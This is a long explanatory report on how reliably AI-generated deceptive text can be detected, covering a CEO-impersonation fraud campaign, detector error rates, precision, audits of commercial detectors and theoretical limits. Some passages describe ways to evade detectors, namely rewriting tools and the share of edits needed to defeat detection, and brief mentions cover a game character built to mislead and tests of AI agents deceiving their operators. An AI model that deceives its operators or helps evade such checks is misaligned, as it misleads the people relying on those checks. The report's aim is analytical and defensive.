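# How reliably AI-generated deception can be detected, and what can protect decisions instead

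## Deceptive content, detectors and how errors are counted

Deceptive content is text, audio, images or video made to give someone a false belief, usually so that they will act on it. Forged letters and fake invoices are old, but language models have made them much easier to write and tailor to each recipient. One defence is a detector, which is software that judges either whether AI made a piece of content or whether the content is false or fraudulent.

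In early August 2026 a fraudster sent more than a million emails in three days, posing as the chief executives of the companies that received them. According to Microsoft (2026), which detected the campaign, the fraudster told accounts payable departments to make a bank transfer of nearly $50,000. Below the executive's signature, the emails included an itemised invoice in the branding of ServiceNow, a software company that was not involved, followed by a forged exchange in which the executive and ServiceNow's president discussed the purchase.

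Microsoft found signs that AI had helped write these emails, such as long explanatory comments in the code behind the email's layout, which are common in AI-generated code. Those signs did not show how much of the content AI had produced. The fraud was easier to establish, because the "forwarded" messages lacked the data that real forwarding leaves behind, the displayed name did not match the sender's address, and replies went to a web domain that the fraudster had registered days earlier. None of these clues depends on whether a person or AI wrote the text. A clerk could have uncovered the fraud without any software by ringing the chief executive on a known number.

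Nobody has a good count of how much fraud of this kind involves AI. IC3, the FBI's centre for internet crime complaints, lists $3 billion of losses in 2025 to business email compromise, its category for such scams. The news site PPC Land reports that about $30 million of those losses, or 1%, were labelled as involving AI, but IC3's analysts applied the label only when the complainant mentioned AI. The 1% is therefore closer to a measure of how often victims noticed AI than of how often scammers used it. A single case described in ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) involves about $129 million, more than four times the labelled total.

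### Who made it, and whether it deceives

People often confuse whether AI made a piece of content with whether the content is deceptive. These are separate questions. A payment email, for example, can be honest or deceptive whether a person or an AI wrote it.

| | It deceives | It does not deceive |
|---|---|---|
| AI made it | A model drafts a payment request in the name of a chief executive who knows nothing about it | A model drafts a supplier's reminder about a real unpaid bill |
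| A person made it | A fraudster types a fake invoice by hand | A chief executive types a genuine request to pay |

The same distinction matters in emergencies. *CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026) studies social media posts about disasters, which rescue services increasingly use to work out where help is needed. Zhou and Zhan note that false rumours can come from people and that a model can pass on an official warning accurately. Someone who needs rescue might also ask a language model to translate a plea for help or correct its grammar. A rescue service that rejected every post produced with AI would miss that plea but could still accept false rumours written by people.

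Research on human readers has also often confused whether a text is AI-generated with whether it is false. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) objects to studies that ask people to sort items into real and fake, because a machine's paraphrase of a true story then counts as misinformation. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) measured the two judgements separately and found that participants judged truth more accurately than origin. When AI text was truthful, they were right about its origin 44.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance, and about its truth 65.8% of the time. For fake AI text, the figures were 58.6% and 75.1%. The texts came from models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old, so the gap between the two judgements is more useful than the exact figures, which probably won't carry over.

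Deception also differs from falsehood. An honest mistake is false but not deceptive. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, counts such mistakes as misinformation because it defines the term without regard to intent. True statements can also deceive. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) reports on a game character built to mislead. 95.8% of its deception worked by misdirection, through true statements and selective framing, and a fact-checker looking for false sentences would not have caught this misdirection.

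Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, found no consistent definition of LLM-generated text in the research literature, where the term can cover anything from a machine translation to an essay that a model wrote from a one-line request. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, try to clarify the term by separating the source of a text's ideas from the source of its prose. A person may write up a model's ideas in their own words, or have a model polish an argument that is entirely theirs.

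Whether a detector has made an error depends on how AI text is defined. Desai and colleagues counted any human text that had passed through a model as AI prose, and the lightest edits in their tests changed a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram, a commercial detector, labels a text as AI-assisted only when the editing exceeds a threshold. If Pangram labels a lightly corrected essay as human, the label is correct under its own definition but a miss under Desai and colleagues' definition.

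### Kinds of detector

Authorship detectors look for traces of AI in the content itself. Some are statistical tests that measure, for instance, the probability a language model assigns to the exact sequence of words, since an unusually high probability can indicate machine writing. Others are classifiers trained on large collections of labelled human and AI examples. Desai and colleagues show that a general-purpose model can now also act as a detector, without special training, when asked who wrote the text.

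Deception detectors have a different target. Truth checkers compare a claim with outside evidence, and Wei and colleagues describe versions in which a language model retrieves the evidence and weighs it. Fraud checkers look at the circumstances of a message, such as its sender, its links and the request it makes. They are the tools that fit the clues in the ServiceNow emails. (Catching a model that lies to its own operators is a separate problem, with tests of its own, such as *DecepEval* (2026), which examines when AI agents deceive.)

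### Error rates and the threshold

Most detectors produce a score, and a person or a company then picks a threshold, the score at or above which the detector flags an item. Two kinds of error follow. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, an audit of four AI-text detectors, define them in a way that carries over to any detector. Write *s* for the score and *t* for the threshold:

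- The false positive rate is the probability that *s* ≥ *t* when the item is innocent. For an authorship detector, it is the share of human texts that the detector wrongly flags.
- The false negative rate is the probability that *s* < *t* when the item is a target. It is the share of AI texts, or of frauds, that the detector misses. The remainder, 1 minus the false negative rate, is the true positive rate.

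Raising the threshold means the detector flags fewer innocent authors but misses more targets, and lowering it has the reverse effect. Either error rate therefore means little without the other. For example, a detector that flags nothing has a false positive rate of zero but misses every target.

There is no natural place to put the threshold. Jabarian and Imas first looked for the setting that maximised the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. For Pangram, it was 0.0021 on restaurant reviews and 1.0 on novels, so a score of 0.5 would mark a restaurant review as AI and a passage from a novel as human. They also propose that an institution decide how many false accusations it will tolerate, say 0.5% of human texts, then adjust the threshold to stay under that cap and measure how much AI text the detector still catches. A school might choose a very low cap, while a platform that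 only sends flagged reviews to a second check could accept a higher one.

Two careful evaluations could also report different false negative rates for identical detector output if they count mixed results differently. Some detectors return a verdict of "mixed", meaning part human and part AI. The research organisation Epoch AI tested passages that were wholly one or the other, and counted "mixed" on an AI passage as a miss. Desai and colleagues instead used the share of the text that Pangram attributed to AI, counted AI-assisted portions as half, and called the document AI if the total reached 0.5.

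Researchers can compare detectors without fixing a threshold by using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a detector gives a random target item a higher score than a random non-target item. A perfect detector gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. Zhou and Zhan ran fourteen detector configurations on short disaster posts and found values between 0.402 and 0.517, about as good as guessing.

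AUROC summarises how well a detector ranks items over all possible thresholds, but a user has to choose one. It also stays the same whether targets are common or rare, which is a serious limitation.

### Base rates and precision

Error rates describe what a detector does when the truth is already known. A teacher looking at a flagged essay has the opposite problem: the flag is known and the truth isn't. The number the teacher needs is precision, the share of flagged items that really are targets. It depends on the error rates and also on the base rate, the share of targets among all the items examined:

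precision = (base rate × true positive rate) / (base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

The numerator is the share of all items that the detector flags correctly, and the denominator is that share plus the share it flags by mistake.

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) works through an example with invented but plausible numbers. A detector examines 10,000 essays, 1% of them AI-written. It catches 95% of the AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of the human ones.

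| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Human-written | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flags are correct, so precision is about 16%. The formula gives the same answer: 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0495) ≈ 0.16. A teacher who treated every flag as proof would accuse about five honest students for every student who had used AI.

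The detector in this example can still be useful. A flag raises the chance that an essay is AI-written from 1% to 16%, which may well justify a conversation with the student, and an essay without a flag is almost certainly human-written. The precision is low because so few of the essays are AI-written. Schnell calculates that if half of the 10,000 essays were AI-written, the same detector would make 4,750 correct flags and 250 wrong ones, for a precision of 95%.

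For 95% of flags to be correct when only 1% of essays are AI-written, the detector could wrongly flag just 5 of the 9,900 human essays, or about one in 2,000, assuming the same true positive rate. Some detectors now do better on test collections. In the trials by Desai and colleagues, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. If those rates held in the classroom, about 99% of its flags would be correct even at the 1% base rate. Whether they hold outside the tests still has to be measured. Deception may be far rarer than 1% on a large platform, in which case a detector would need an even lower false positive rate for the same share of its flags to be correct.

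Reporting a percentage does not solve these problems. Schnell imagines an instructor who pastes in an essay and reads "98% AI-generated". The figure might be the probability that AI wrote the essay, the fraction of sentences that look AI-like, a percentile within some reference collection, or a raw score rescaled to resemble a probability. Even a true probability depends on an assumed base rate, and the maker may have calibrated the software on an even split of AI and human writing, a mix very different from that in the instructor's class.

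Precision also depends on what a detector is meant to find. If every email an authorship detector flagged was AI-written, but most were honest reminders about real bills, it could have perfect precision for authorship and would still have poor precision for fraud.

### Four positions

Researchers disagree about how far detection can protect anyone, and four positions recur:

- Detectors can be relied on. Jabarian and Imas hold that the best commercial tools already make few enough errors for institutions to build policy on them, provided that someone sets the threshold deliberately and audits the tools regularly.
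- Detection cannot be made reliable. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) argues that as AI text comes to resemble human text, the performance of any detector must sink towards chance, and the statistician Tewari (2025), in *It's starting to look like we'll never come up with a good way …*, expects evasion to keep detectors from gaining a lasting upper hand.
- Content should carry proof of where it came from, through watermarks (hidden statistical patterns that an AI system puts into its output) or signed records of origin, because, as Schnell argues, evidence preserved while a work is being made can supply what the finished prose lacks.
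- Evaluation should measure decisions instead of content. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, argue that a defence against impersonation succeeds only if the recipient does not complete the action the deceiver wants, whatever the software concluded about the video or the voice.

Optimists and pessimists about detectors disagree mainly about whether human and AI writing will stay distinguishable, especially when an author tries to hide the difference. Proof of origin depends on whether the companies that build AI systems will mark their output and whether the marks will survive editing and copying. Ho and colleagues accept that classifying media remains useful for content moderation and forensic work. They disagree with the other camps about whether knowing the origin of a message, even with certainty, stops a finance clerk from sending the money. That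 depends on whether a warning or a phone call comes before the transfer and whether the clerk heeds it.

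## The case for relying on detectors

Institutions that need to know who wrote a text usually have far more text than skilled readers can check. Fortune (2025) notes that heavy users of AI writing tools can recognise AI text accurately, and that a panel of human evaluators can beat software in a controlled setting. But few people have this skill, and individual judgements vary. Software applies the same rule to every document and doesn't tire. Supporters of detectors think the best software is now accurate enough for this work, and some companies have acted on that view. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Pangram partners with the newsletter platform Substack and works with NewsGuard, which rates news outlets, and with the content moderation company Tremau.

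### Statistical tests

The older way to detect AI text is a statistical test based on word probabilities. Given the words so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The test runs a finished text through such a model and records how probable each word was. The usual measure is surprisal, −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the word's probability. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has 10 bits.

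Here are two versions of a line from a payment email, both beginning with "Please". The probabilities are invented.

| Writer | Second word | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Average surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | process (1/8) | the (1/2) | attached (1/4) | invoice (1/2) | 1.75 bits |
| A colleague | sort (1/256) | the (1/2) | Leeds (1/1,024) | invoice (1/4) | 5.25 bits |

A test that flagged every average below 3 bits would get both right. AI text tends to have low surprisal because models mostly choose words that they rate as likely. But the test could also flag human writing, since plenty of clerks would write "Please process the attached invoice". It could flag famous human texts too. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, by Pangram's founders, Emi and Spero (2024), gives the example of the Declaration of Independence, which has low surprisal because language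 models have seen it in training.

Researchers have refined the idea several times. GLTR (2019) uses each word's probability and its rank among the model's candidates. DetectGPT (2023) compares a text with slightly reworded copies of itself. A model's own output tends to be more probable than the reworded copies, while human writing shows no such tendency. In the example, changing "process" to "handle" would probably lower the first line's probability, but changing "Leeds" to "attached" would raise the second line's. Binoculars (2024) uses two models and divides the text's surprisal by the average surprisal of one model's predictions when scored by the other. This adjusts for subjects in which any next word is hard to guess.

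These tests are attractive partly because they need no labelled examples. However, Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026), in *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection*, found that the leading ones work well mainly when a model continues a human passage. Their performance drops sharply when the model follows an instruction, which is how a fraudster would normally use it. The tests are run without the instruction, and the models' predictions also become more certain or agree more closely when there is one, which shrinks the signal that Binoculars and its relatives rely on.

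The results on recent models are very poor. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) had AI models rewrite passages from scientific papers. They set each detector's threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1%. On text from five frontier models, Binoculars caught less than 1% of passages, and Fast-DetectGPT, a quicker successor to DetectGPT, caught little more than 1%. Anyone arguing for detectors today has to rely on a different technology.

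### Trained classifiers

The choice of training examples heavily affects what a classifier learns. If the human examples were mostly restaurant reviews and the AI examples mostly essays, the classifier could succeed by learning to tell reviews from essays. To avoid this, Emi and Spero use what they call mirror prompts, which ask a language model to write a counterpart to each human text on the same topic and of the same length. For instance, they would pair a three-star review of a café with an AI-written three-star review of the same café.

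They began with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier. Adding more randomly chosen examples soon stopped helping, and accuracy levelled off at about 98%, because most texts were so easy that the classifier learned almost nothing from them. Their solution was to look for the hard ones:

1. Train a first classifier on a sample of human texts and their AI mirrors.
2. Run it on the whole pool of human texts. Every text it flags is a false positive, because people wrote all of them.
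3. Take up to 10,000 of these false positives from each kind of writing, and generate an AI mirror of each.
4. Add both to the training set, retrain, and repeat for as long as the classifier improves.

Without the mirrors in step 3, the classifier could learn that anything resembling a stiff, formulaic review is human, and it would then miss such reviews when AI wrote them. The mirrors force it to find other differences between human and AI reviews. On texts that Emi and Spero had kept out of training, the false positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02%.

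That figure comes from the company that sells the detector, and it applies to the kinds of writing in the training pool. In a test described in the same report, Emi and Spero left all email out of training, and the classifier wrongly flagged 0.8% of the emails in a large archive from the energy company Enron. After they trained it on part of that archive, it made no errors on 1,000 emails from the rest.

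The main objection to this approach is that a classifier depends on its training data, so the problem recurs when new AI models appear. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) describes a test on 100 scientific abstracts soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.4. Pangram's detector judged 66% of GPT-5.4's versions to be fully human, although nobody had tried to disguise them. The detector did much better after an update in May 2026. Unfamiliar kinds of writing cause similar failures. Pangram reports that its newer Pangram 4 catches more than 99% of AI text with a false positive rate of 0.004%, but Huang and colleagues found that it caught only 36% of mathematical proofs by frontier models.

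Supporters can point out that retraining helped in both cases. The detectors that Huang and colleagues trained on mathematical writing caught around 90% of the proofs at a false positive rate of 0.1%, so the proofs contained detectable traces. I think a classifier can be very accurate on what it has been trained to recognise, but its users need to know how long its maker takes to update it for anything else.

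### An independent audit and the policy cap

The strongest evidence for relying on detectors comes from an independent test by Jabarian and Imas, two economists at the University of Chicago. They collected 1,992 human texts from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every text. The economists then ran all the texts through three commercial detectors (Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero) and RoBERTa, an open-source classifier from 2020 trained on the output of the much older GPT-2.

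Scores aren't comparable between detectors, so the economists also compared the products under what they call a policy cap, a limit on false positives that an institution chooses before setting a threshold. Each range below covers the four AI models.

| Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged, threshold 0.5 | AI texts missed, threshold 0.5 | AI texts missed under a 0.5% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0.1–0.4% |
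| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% | 0.8–23.0% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 100% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% | over 99% |

Only Pangram met the 0.5% cap on false accusations and still detected well. GPTZero missed 100% of AI texts under that cap because it could meet it only by flagging nothing. It gives nearly all texts extreme scores, and it wrongly flagged 0.71% of human texts, about 14 of them, at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. Under a 1% cap, GPTZero missed no more than 2.9% of any model's texts, so an institution willing to accept that higher cap would have had a second usable product.

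Pangram wrongly flagged short texts more often. With thresholds tuned to each kind of writing, it wrongly flagged none of the novel excerpts, résumés or blog posts, but 0.5% of Amazon reviews and 0.75% of restaurant reviews. For texts under 50 words, those rates rose to 1.9% and 2.5%, several times the cap. This is a problem for a platform that wants to remove fake reviews, since many reviews are that short. The AI model that wrote the text made the most difference for OriginalityAI, which at a threshold of 0.5 missed 2.7% of Gemini's texts and 37.3% of Claude Opus 4's.

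Jabarian and Imas also put every AI text through StealthGPT, a commercial tool that rewrites text to pass as human. Pangram missed at most 5% of the rewritten texts in any combination of genre and model, and none of the novels. OriginalityAI missed up to 21%, and GPTZero between 26% and 77%. Using one tool on its default setting is a fairly mild test of evasion. Epoch AI has separately tested text in which a model imitates a particular author.

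Pangram's results are impressive but have some limits. Zero errors on 1,992 human texts are compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 0.15%, even if those texts were a random sample of what the detector will be used on. The corpus is too small to test the study's strictest cap on false positives, 0.01%, because one wrongly flagged text would put the rate at 0.05%. Some of the AI texts were also easier to recognise than a real deceiver's would be. One of them, meant to be an AI version of a short joke from a blog, is Claude Sonnet 4's refusal to write it.

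Two University of Chicago programmes and the Google Cloud Research Program funded the study, and both economists declare no financial or personal conflicts of interest. Google makes one of the four AI models in the test but none of the detectors.

Cost is not much of an obstacle. Pangram's fees came to about 2.3 cents for each AI text it correctly flagged, compared with 4.2 cents for OriginalityAI and 5.7 cents for GPTZero. Costs vary more among general-purpose models. In the trials by Desai and colleagues, checking 1,000 documents cost $1.39 with one of Meta's Muse Spark models and $89 with the largest Qwen3.8 model.

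*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) raises the main objection to the audit. It accepts the accuracy figures but denies that they make a detector's score a valid sign of a text's origin in every context. Pangram's own documentation for version 4.1, for example, excludes AI translations and reference sections from the detector's scope. Jabarian and Imas don't expect their results to last, because they foresee an arms race between detectors, AI models and rewriting tools. They recommend regular public audits, similar to the stress tests that regulators apply to banks. Their findings about the models of 2025 are also compatible with the view that detection must eventually fail.

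### Measuring trends across many texts

A detector that can't settle a single case may still measure a trend, provided that its error rates are known. Suppose that a share *p* of some web pages contains AI text. The share that the detector flags, *q*, consists of the AI pages it catches plus the human pages it flags by mistake:

*q* = *p* × true positive rate + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate

Rearranging gives the share that the researcher wants:

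*p* = (*q* − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, applied a more elaborate version of this correction to 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-written or AI-edited text. The share had grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

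The study measured the false positive rate on pages from before 2022, when there was very little AI text on the web, and counted flags on those pages as errors. To check this assumption, it ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 of the old pages. Pangram 4 flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593 flagged by the study's main detector, an open model from Pangram.

The old pages also showed that a detector's error rate can be much higher on the real web than in the laboratory. The researchers had set the main detector's threshold so that it would wrongly flag 1% of human texts in a test collection. It flagged 4.5% of old English-only web pages and 28.5% of old bilingual ones, possibly because it was reacting to website templates. If the detector flagged 30% of recent pages in both groups, and its true positive rate were 72.5%, its average on English benchmarks, the formula would give an AI share of about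 38% for the English-only pages and 3% for the bilingual ones. An uncorrected count would show no difference between the groups.

The full model estimates error rates separately for different languages, text lengths and types of site, and it carries the uncertainty about those rates into the final estimate. Its weak point is the true positive rate, because nobody knows which recent web pages AI wrote. Visokay and colleagues had to measure misses on labelled collections instead, some of which contain text from 2023 models. If text from newer models is harder to detect, the 24% is too low. A detector that has started to miss more AI text would look the same in the web data as a slowdown in the spread of AI text, so the model relies on an assumption about how much the detector's performance has changed.

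The correction also doesn't help an individual author. It works because false flags make up a roughly known share of a large total, but no formula can identify which flags are false. Visokay and colleagues illustrate this with the Caine Prize for African Writing. In October 2026 the prize placed its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The story's author denies using AI, and the review had not concluded when Visokay and colleagues wrote. The 24% does not measure deception either, because it includes honest businesses that had AI tidy up their home pages.

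### Raising costs and choosing what to review

Detectors could also protect people without catching every deceiver, by forcing deceivers to make more attempts. *Finding AI-Generated Faces in the Wild* (Aniano Porcile, Gindi and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector for AI-made profile photographs that LinkedIn had used and since replaced. With the false positive rate fixed at 0.5%, the detector caught 98% of faces from the image generators it had trained on. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of getting through, someone setting up fake accounts would need an average of 50 attempts for each photo that survived.

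One objection is that deceivers can switch to another generator. The detector caught 84.5% of faces from generators new to it, so a deceiver would still need six or seven attempts on average to succeed. But it caught only 19.4% of faces from Midjourney, which lowers the average to little more than one. Aniano Porcile and colleagues expected that adding such images to the training set would largely fix the problem. The platform therefore has to keep retraining its detector as deceivers look for new tools it can't yet catch.

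Rewriting text to evade detectors can also make the content worse. Jabarian and Imas print a rewritten news story about a failed bill in North Dakota. The rewriting tool added a "recent court loss" that appears nowhere in the original, and some of its sentences barely make sense. Many sentences like that could expose a fraudster posing as a chief executive. But the tools differ, and *DAMAGE* (2025), a study by a detector vendor, sorts them into three tiers by fluency.

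Whether higher costs deter anyone depends on what a success is worth. A fake review earns very little, so having to make fifty times as many attempts could make the business pointless. But in payment fraud, a filter that stopped 98% of the million or so emails in the August 2026 campaign would still have let through about 20,000, each a request for nearly $50,000.

Detectors can also help people decide where to look. In Schnell's example, a reviewer who read only the 590 flagged essays could find 95 of the 100 written by AI. This use is more modest than automatic punishment and closer to what the makers recommend. Emi and Spero strongly discourage treating their detector as the sole judge of academic integrity, and say it can't establish whether a text is true.

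However, the review has to add evidence that the detector didn't have. For a flagged essay, that could be drafts, notes or a conversation with the student. A teacher who only rereads the essay has much the same evidence as the software and may be worse at interpreting it. For a suspicious payment request, the new evidence could come from a phone call to the supposed sender, though a company that can make that call for every large payment has less need of the flag.

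## The case that detection cannot be made reliable

Retraining repaired many of the failures described so far because AI text still differed from human text in ways a classifier could learn. Pessimists expect those differences to shrink until there is too little left to learn. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues put this argument in mathematical form in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023; revised journal version 2025). Their result limits how well any possible detector can perform.

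### Total variation distance

The argument uses total variation distance (TV), which measures how much two probability distributions differ on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a detector sees only the opening of a payment email, and there are three possible openings. The percentages in this example are invented.

| Opening | Human emails | AI emails | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hi" | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
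| "Dear" | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| "I hope this finds you well" | 10% | 30% | 20 points |

TV is half the sum of the differences, so here it is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.2. The sum counts each shift twice, because a smaller share of AI emails in one row means a larger share elsewhere.

TV is also the largest possible gap between a detector's true positive rate and its false positive rate. A detector that flags "I hope this finds you well" catches 30% of AI emails and wrongly flags 10% of human ones. That gap of 20 points is the largest that any choice of openings can give. If the detector also flagged "Dear", it would catch 60% of AI emails but wrongly flag 50% of human ones, and the gap would fall to 10 points.

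When TV is 0, the two kinds of writing are statistically identical and no detector can do better than chance. When TV is 1, no text that one source might produce could come from the other, which Schnell calls "separate worlds of writing". If half the emails are AI-written, the lowest possible error rate is (1 − TV) / 2, which is 40% in the example, compared with 50% for guessing.

### The bound

A real detector reads the whole text, but the same reasoning applies:

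1. A threshold divides all possible texts into those that the detector flags and those that it doesn't. The true positive rate is the probability that an AI text falls in the flagged group, and the false positive rate is the probability that a human text does.
2. TV is the largest difference between those two probabilities for any group of texts. The true positive rate is therefore at most the false positive rate plus TV. It also can't exceed 1.
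3. AUROC is the average true positive rate as the false positive rate runs from 0 to 1. Under the ceiling in step 2, the true positive rate climbs from TV to 1 while the false positive rate goes from 0 to 1 − TV, then stays at 1. The climb adds (1 − TV)(1 + TV)/2 to the average, and the flat part adds TV.

Together these give the bound:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.2, AUROC is at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. A school that tolerates 1% false positives could then catch at most 21% of AI essays. For it to catch 90% at the same false positive rate, TV would have to be at least 0.89. Detection can therefore become unreliable long before AI and human writing are indistinguishable.

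The derivation makes no assumption about how the detector works, so it covers statistical tests, trained classifiers and general-purpose models prompted to classify the text. It also covers watermarks, which are designed to raise TV, though rewriting the text can lower it again.

A detector can fall well short of the ceiling even when it makes the best possible use of the text. In the email example, the best achievable AUROC is about 0.61, and a detector with 1% false positives would catch only 3% of AI emails. Sadasivan and colleagues prove that detectors can reach the ceiling for other distributions, using a construction in which some AI output is text that no person would write. For instance, if a fifth of AI emails began with a chatbot's "Certainly! Here is the email you requested" and the rest looked human, a detector could catch that fifth without flagging any human-written emails.

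One technical objection is that the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is almost 1 for real models. A language model picks its words with a pseudorandom number generator, which starts from a number called a seed. The model can therefore produce only a limited set of texts, and a person is extremely unlikely to write any of them word for word. Sadasivan and colleagues accept this but reply that no practical detector could exploit it without knowing the seed. They show that their bound on detector performance still holds, with a negligible correction, for any detector that runs in a reasonable time.

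### More text from the same source

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accept the bound but argue that it is too pessimistic when a detector can examine several texts from one source. Their example is a Twitter account that might be a bot. One post may reveal very little, but the account may have published hundreds.

Suppose a particular sentence rhythm appears in 50% of human sentences and 60% of AI sentences. For one sentence, TV is 0.1. If a detector counts the rhythm across 100 independent sentences, a person would average 50 and an AI 60, and chance would typically move either count by about 5. With 400 sentences, the averages are 200 and 240, but chance moves the counts by only about 10. The gap grows in proportion to the amount of text, while the chance variation grows with the square root of that amount.

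| Independent sentences | TV | AI sources caught at about 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 0.69 | 38% |
| 400 | 0.96 | 95% |

Chakraborty and colleagues show that the number of samples needed for detection grows as 1/TV², where TV is the distance between the two kinds of writing. Halving TV therefore quadruples the text needed. As long as TV is above zero, enough independent text will make detection as accurate as anyone wants.

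The 1/TV² rule describes the hard case, in which both people and AI show the feature. If 10% of AI sentences instead contained something no person ever writes, TV for one sentence would still be 0.1, but 44 independent sentences would be enough to identify 99% of AI sources with no false positives.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on news articles and encyclopedia passages, using AI versions generated by GPT-2. When a simple classifier was given two texts from the same source instead of one, its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. In another test, paraphrasing reduced detection performance by about 15%, but longer texts were still easier to detect. Because GPT-2 is very old, these results are better evidence that more text helps detection than of how much it helps.

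Schnell points out that the two theoretical results don't conflict. Sadasivan and colleagues describe what happens as human and AI writing become more alike, and Chakraborty and colleagues describe how much evidence a detector needs to detect whatever difference remains. Which result matters more depends on how much text the detector can get.

### When the extra text isn't available

In their survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) note that the amount of text from a single source varies by application. A newsletter writer may have published a hundred issues, while a fraudster may send each victim one five-sentence email, for which TV in the example above is only about 0.18. Someone selling fake reviews can post each one from a different account. If nothing links the accounts, the platform can't pool the evidence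 and has to judge hundreds of reviews separately, each only a few sentences long.

An email provider is sometimes better placed than the recipient to detect deception. Microsoft saw more than a million emails from the August 2026 campaign, while each accounts clerk may have seen only one. But the details that link emails in a campaign, such as the reply address, may already reveal the fraud.

Samples add less evidence when they aren't independent. If most of a million emails are copies of one template, they contain little more evidence about authorship than the template does. Sentences within a document aren't independent either, because neighbouring sentences share a topic and a tone. If the feature in the example always came in blocks of ten sentences that either all showed it or all lacked it, 400 sentences would provide only as much evidence as 40 independent ones, and TV would drop from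 0.96 to about 0.47.

Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to linked sentences. Detection remains possible, but it takes more text when the links are stronger or the linked groups are larger. Sadasivan and colleagues doubt that this makes detectors reliable in practice. They say that a teacher may be unable to ask a student for several essays to settle one suspicion, and that a person may write some of a bot account's posts.

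That last possibility can defeat detection however much text there is. Li, Chakraborty (a different Chakraborty) and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, calculate how much editing this takes. In their model, an editor replaces a certain share of the AI's words with any others. If we apply the model to whole sentences in the example, the editor must replace one in six to defeat detection. If the replacement sentences all lack the feature, its frequency falls from 60% to 60% × 5/6 = 50%, which is the human rate, so even a million sentences would not help a detector tell the two apart. If the editor replaces fewer than one in six, the best detector's error rates still fall towards zero as the text gets longer.

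The general formula for the critical share is 1 − 1/*r*, where *r* compares the AI with the human writer it most resembles. For the word the AI favours most heavily compared with that writer, *r* is the AI's probability of using the word divided by the writer's. In the example, *r* is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, so the critical share is one sixth. If the AI were ten times as likely as that writer to use some word in a particular context, the critical share would be 90%.

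These figures may overstate the work, because the editor in the model replaces words without looking at what the AI chose. An editor who could recognise the feature would need to change only ten sentences in every hundred, all chosen because they had it. But a trained classifier may use thousands of features, and the editor probably wouldn't know which ones.

### Whether AI text must come to resemble human text

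The bound limits detection when TV is small, but nobody can calculate TV directly for today's models because there are far too many possible texts. Sadasivan and colleagues offer two experiments to support their assumption that TV shrinks as models improve. In one, they trained small networks on an artificial language simple enough to compute TV exactly. In the other, they compared four sizes of GPT-2 with text from the web, after sorting the vocabulary into five groups and treating all the words in a group as the same. Larger models came closer to the target text in both experiments.

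This is weak evidence about current models. Reducing a vocabulary to five groups discards most of the differences between texts, so the second method tends to understate the true distance.

Detector results are more informative because the bound also gives a minimum for TV, which must be at least the detector's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) gives an equivalent formula for a test with equal numbers of human and AI texts: TV is at least twice the accuracy, minus 1.

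Pangram's error rates in the audit by Jabarian and Imas imply a TV of about 0.97 or more for the collection they used. Imitating a particular author reduces the distance only slightly. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram missed 10.1% of the imitations and, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*, raised no false alarms on 495 human passages, which implies a TV of roughly 0.9. These estimates have sampling error and apply only to the texts tested, but they are far above 0.2.

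*Uncertainty in Authorship* argues that TV must keep falling because training aims to minimise the difference between AI and human text. That is the aim of only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict human writing. Developers then train this base model to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. This second stage, called post-training, does not specifically reward the model for writing as people do.

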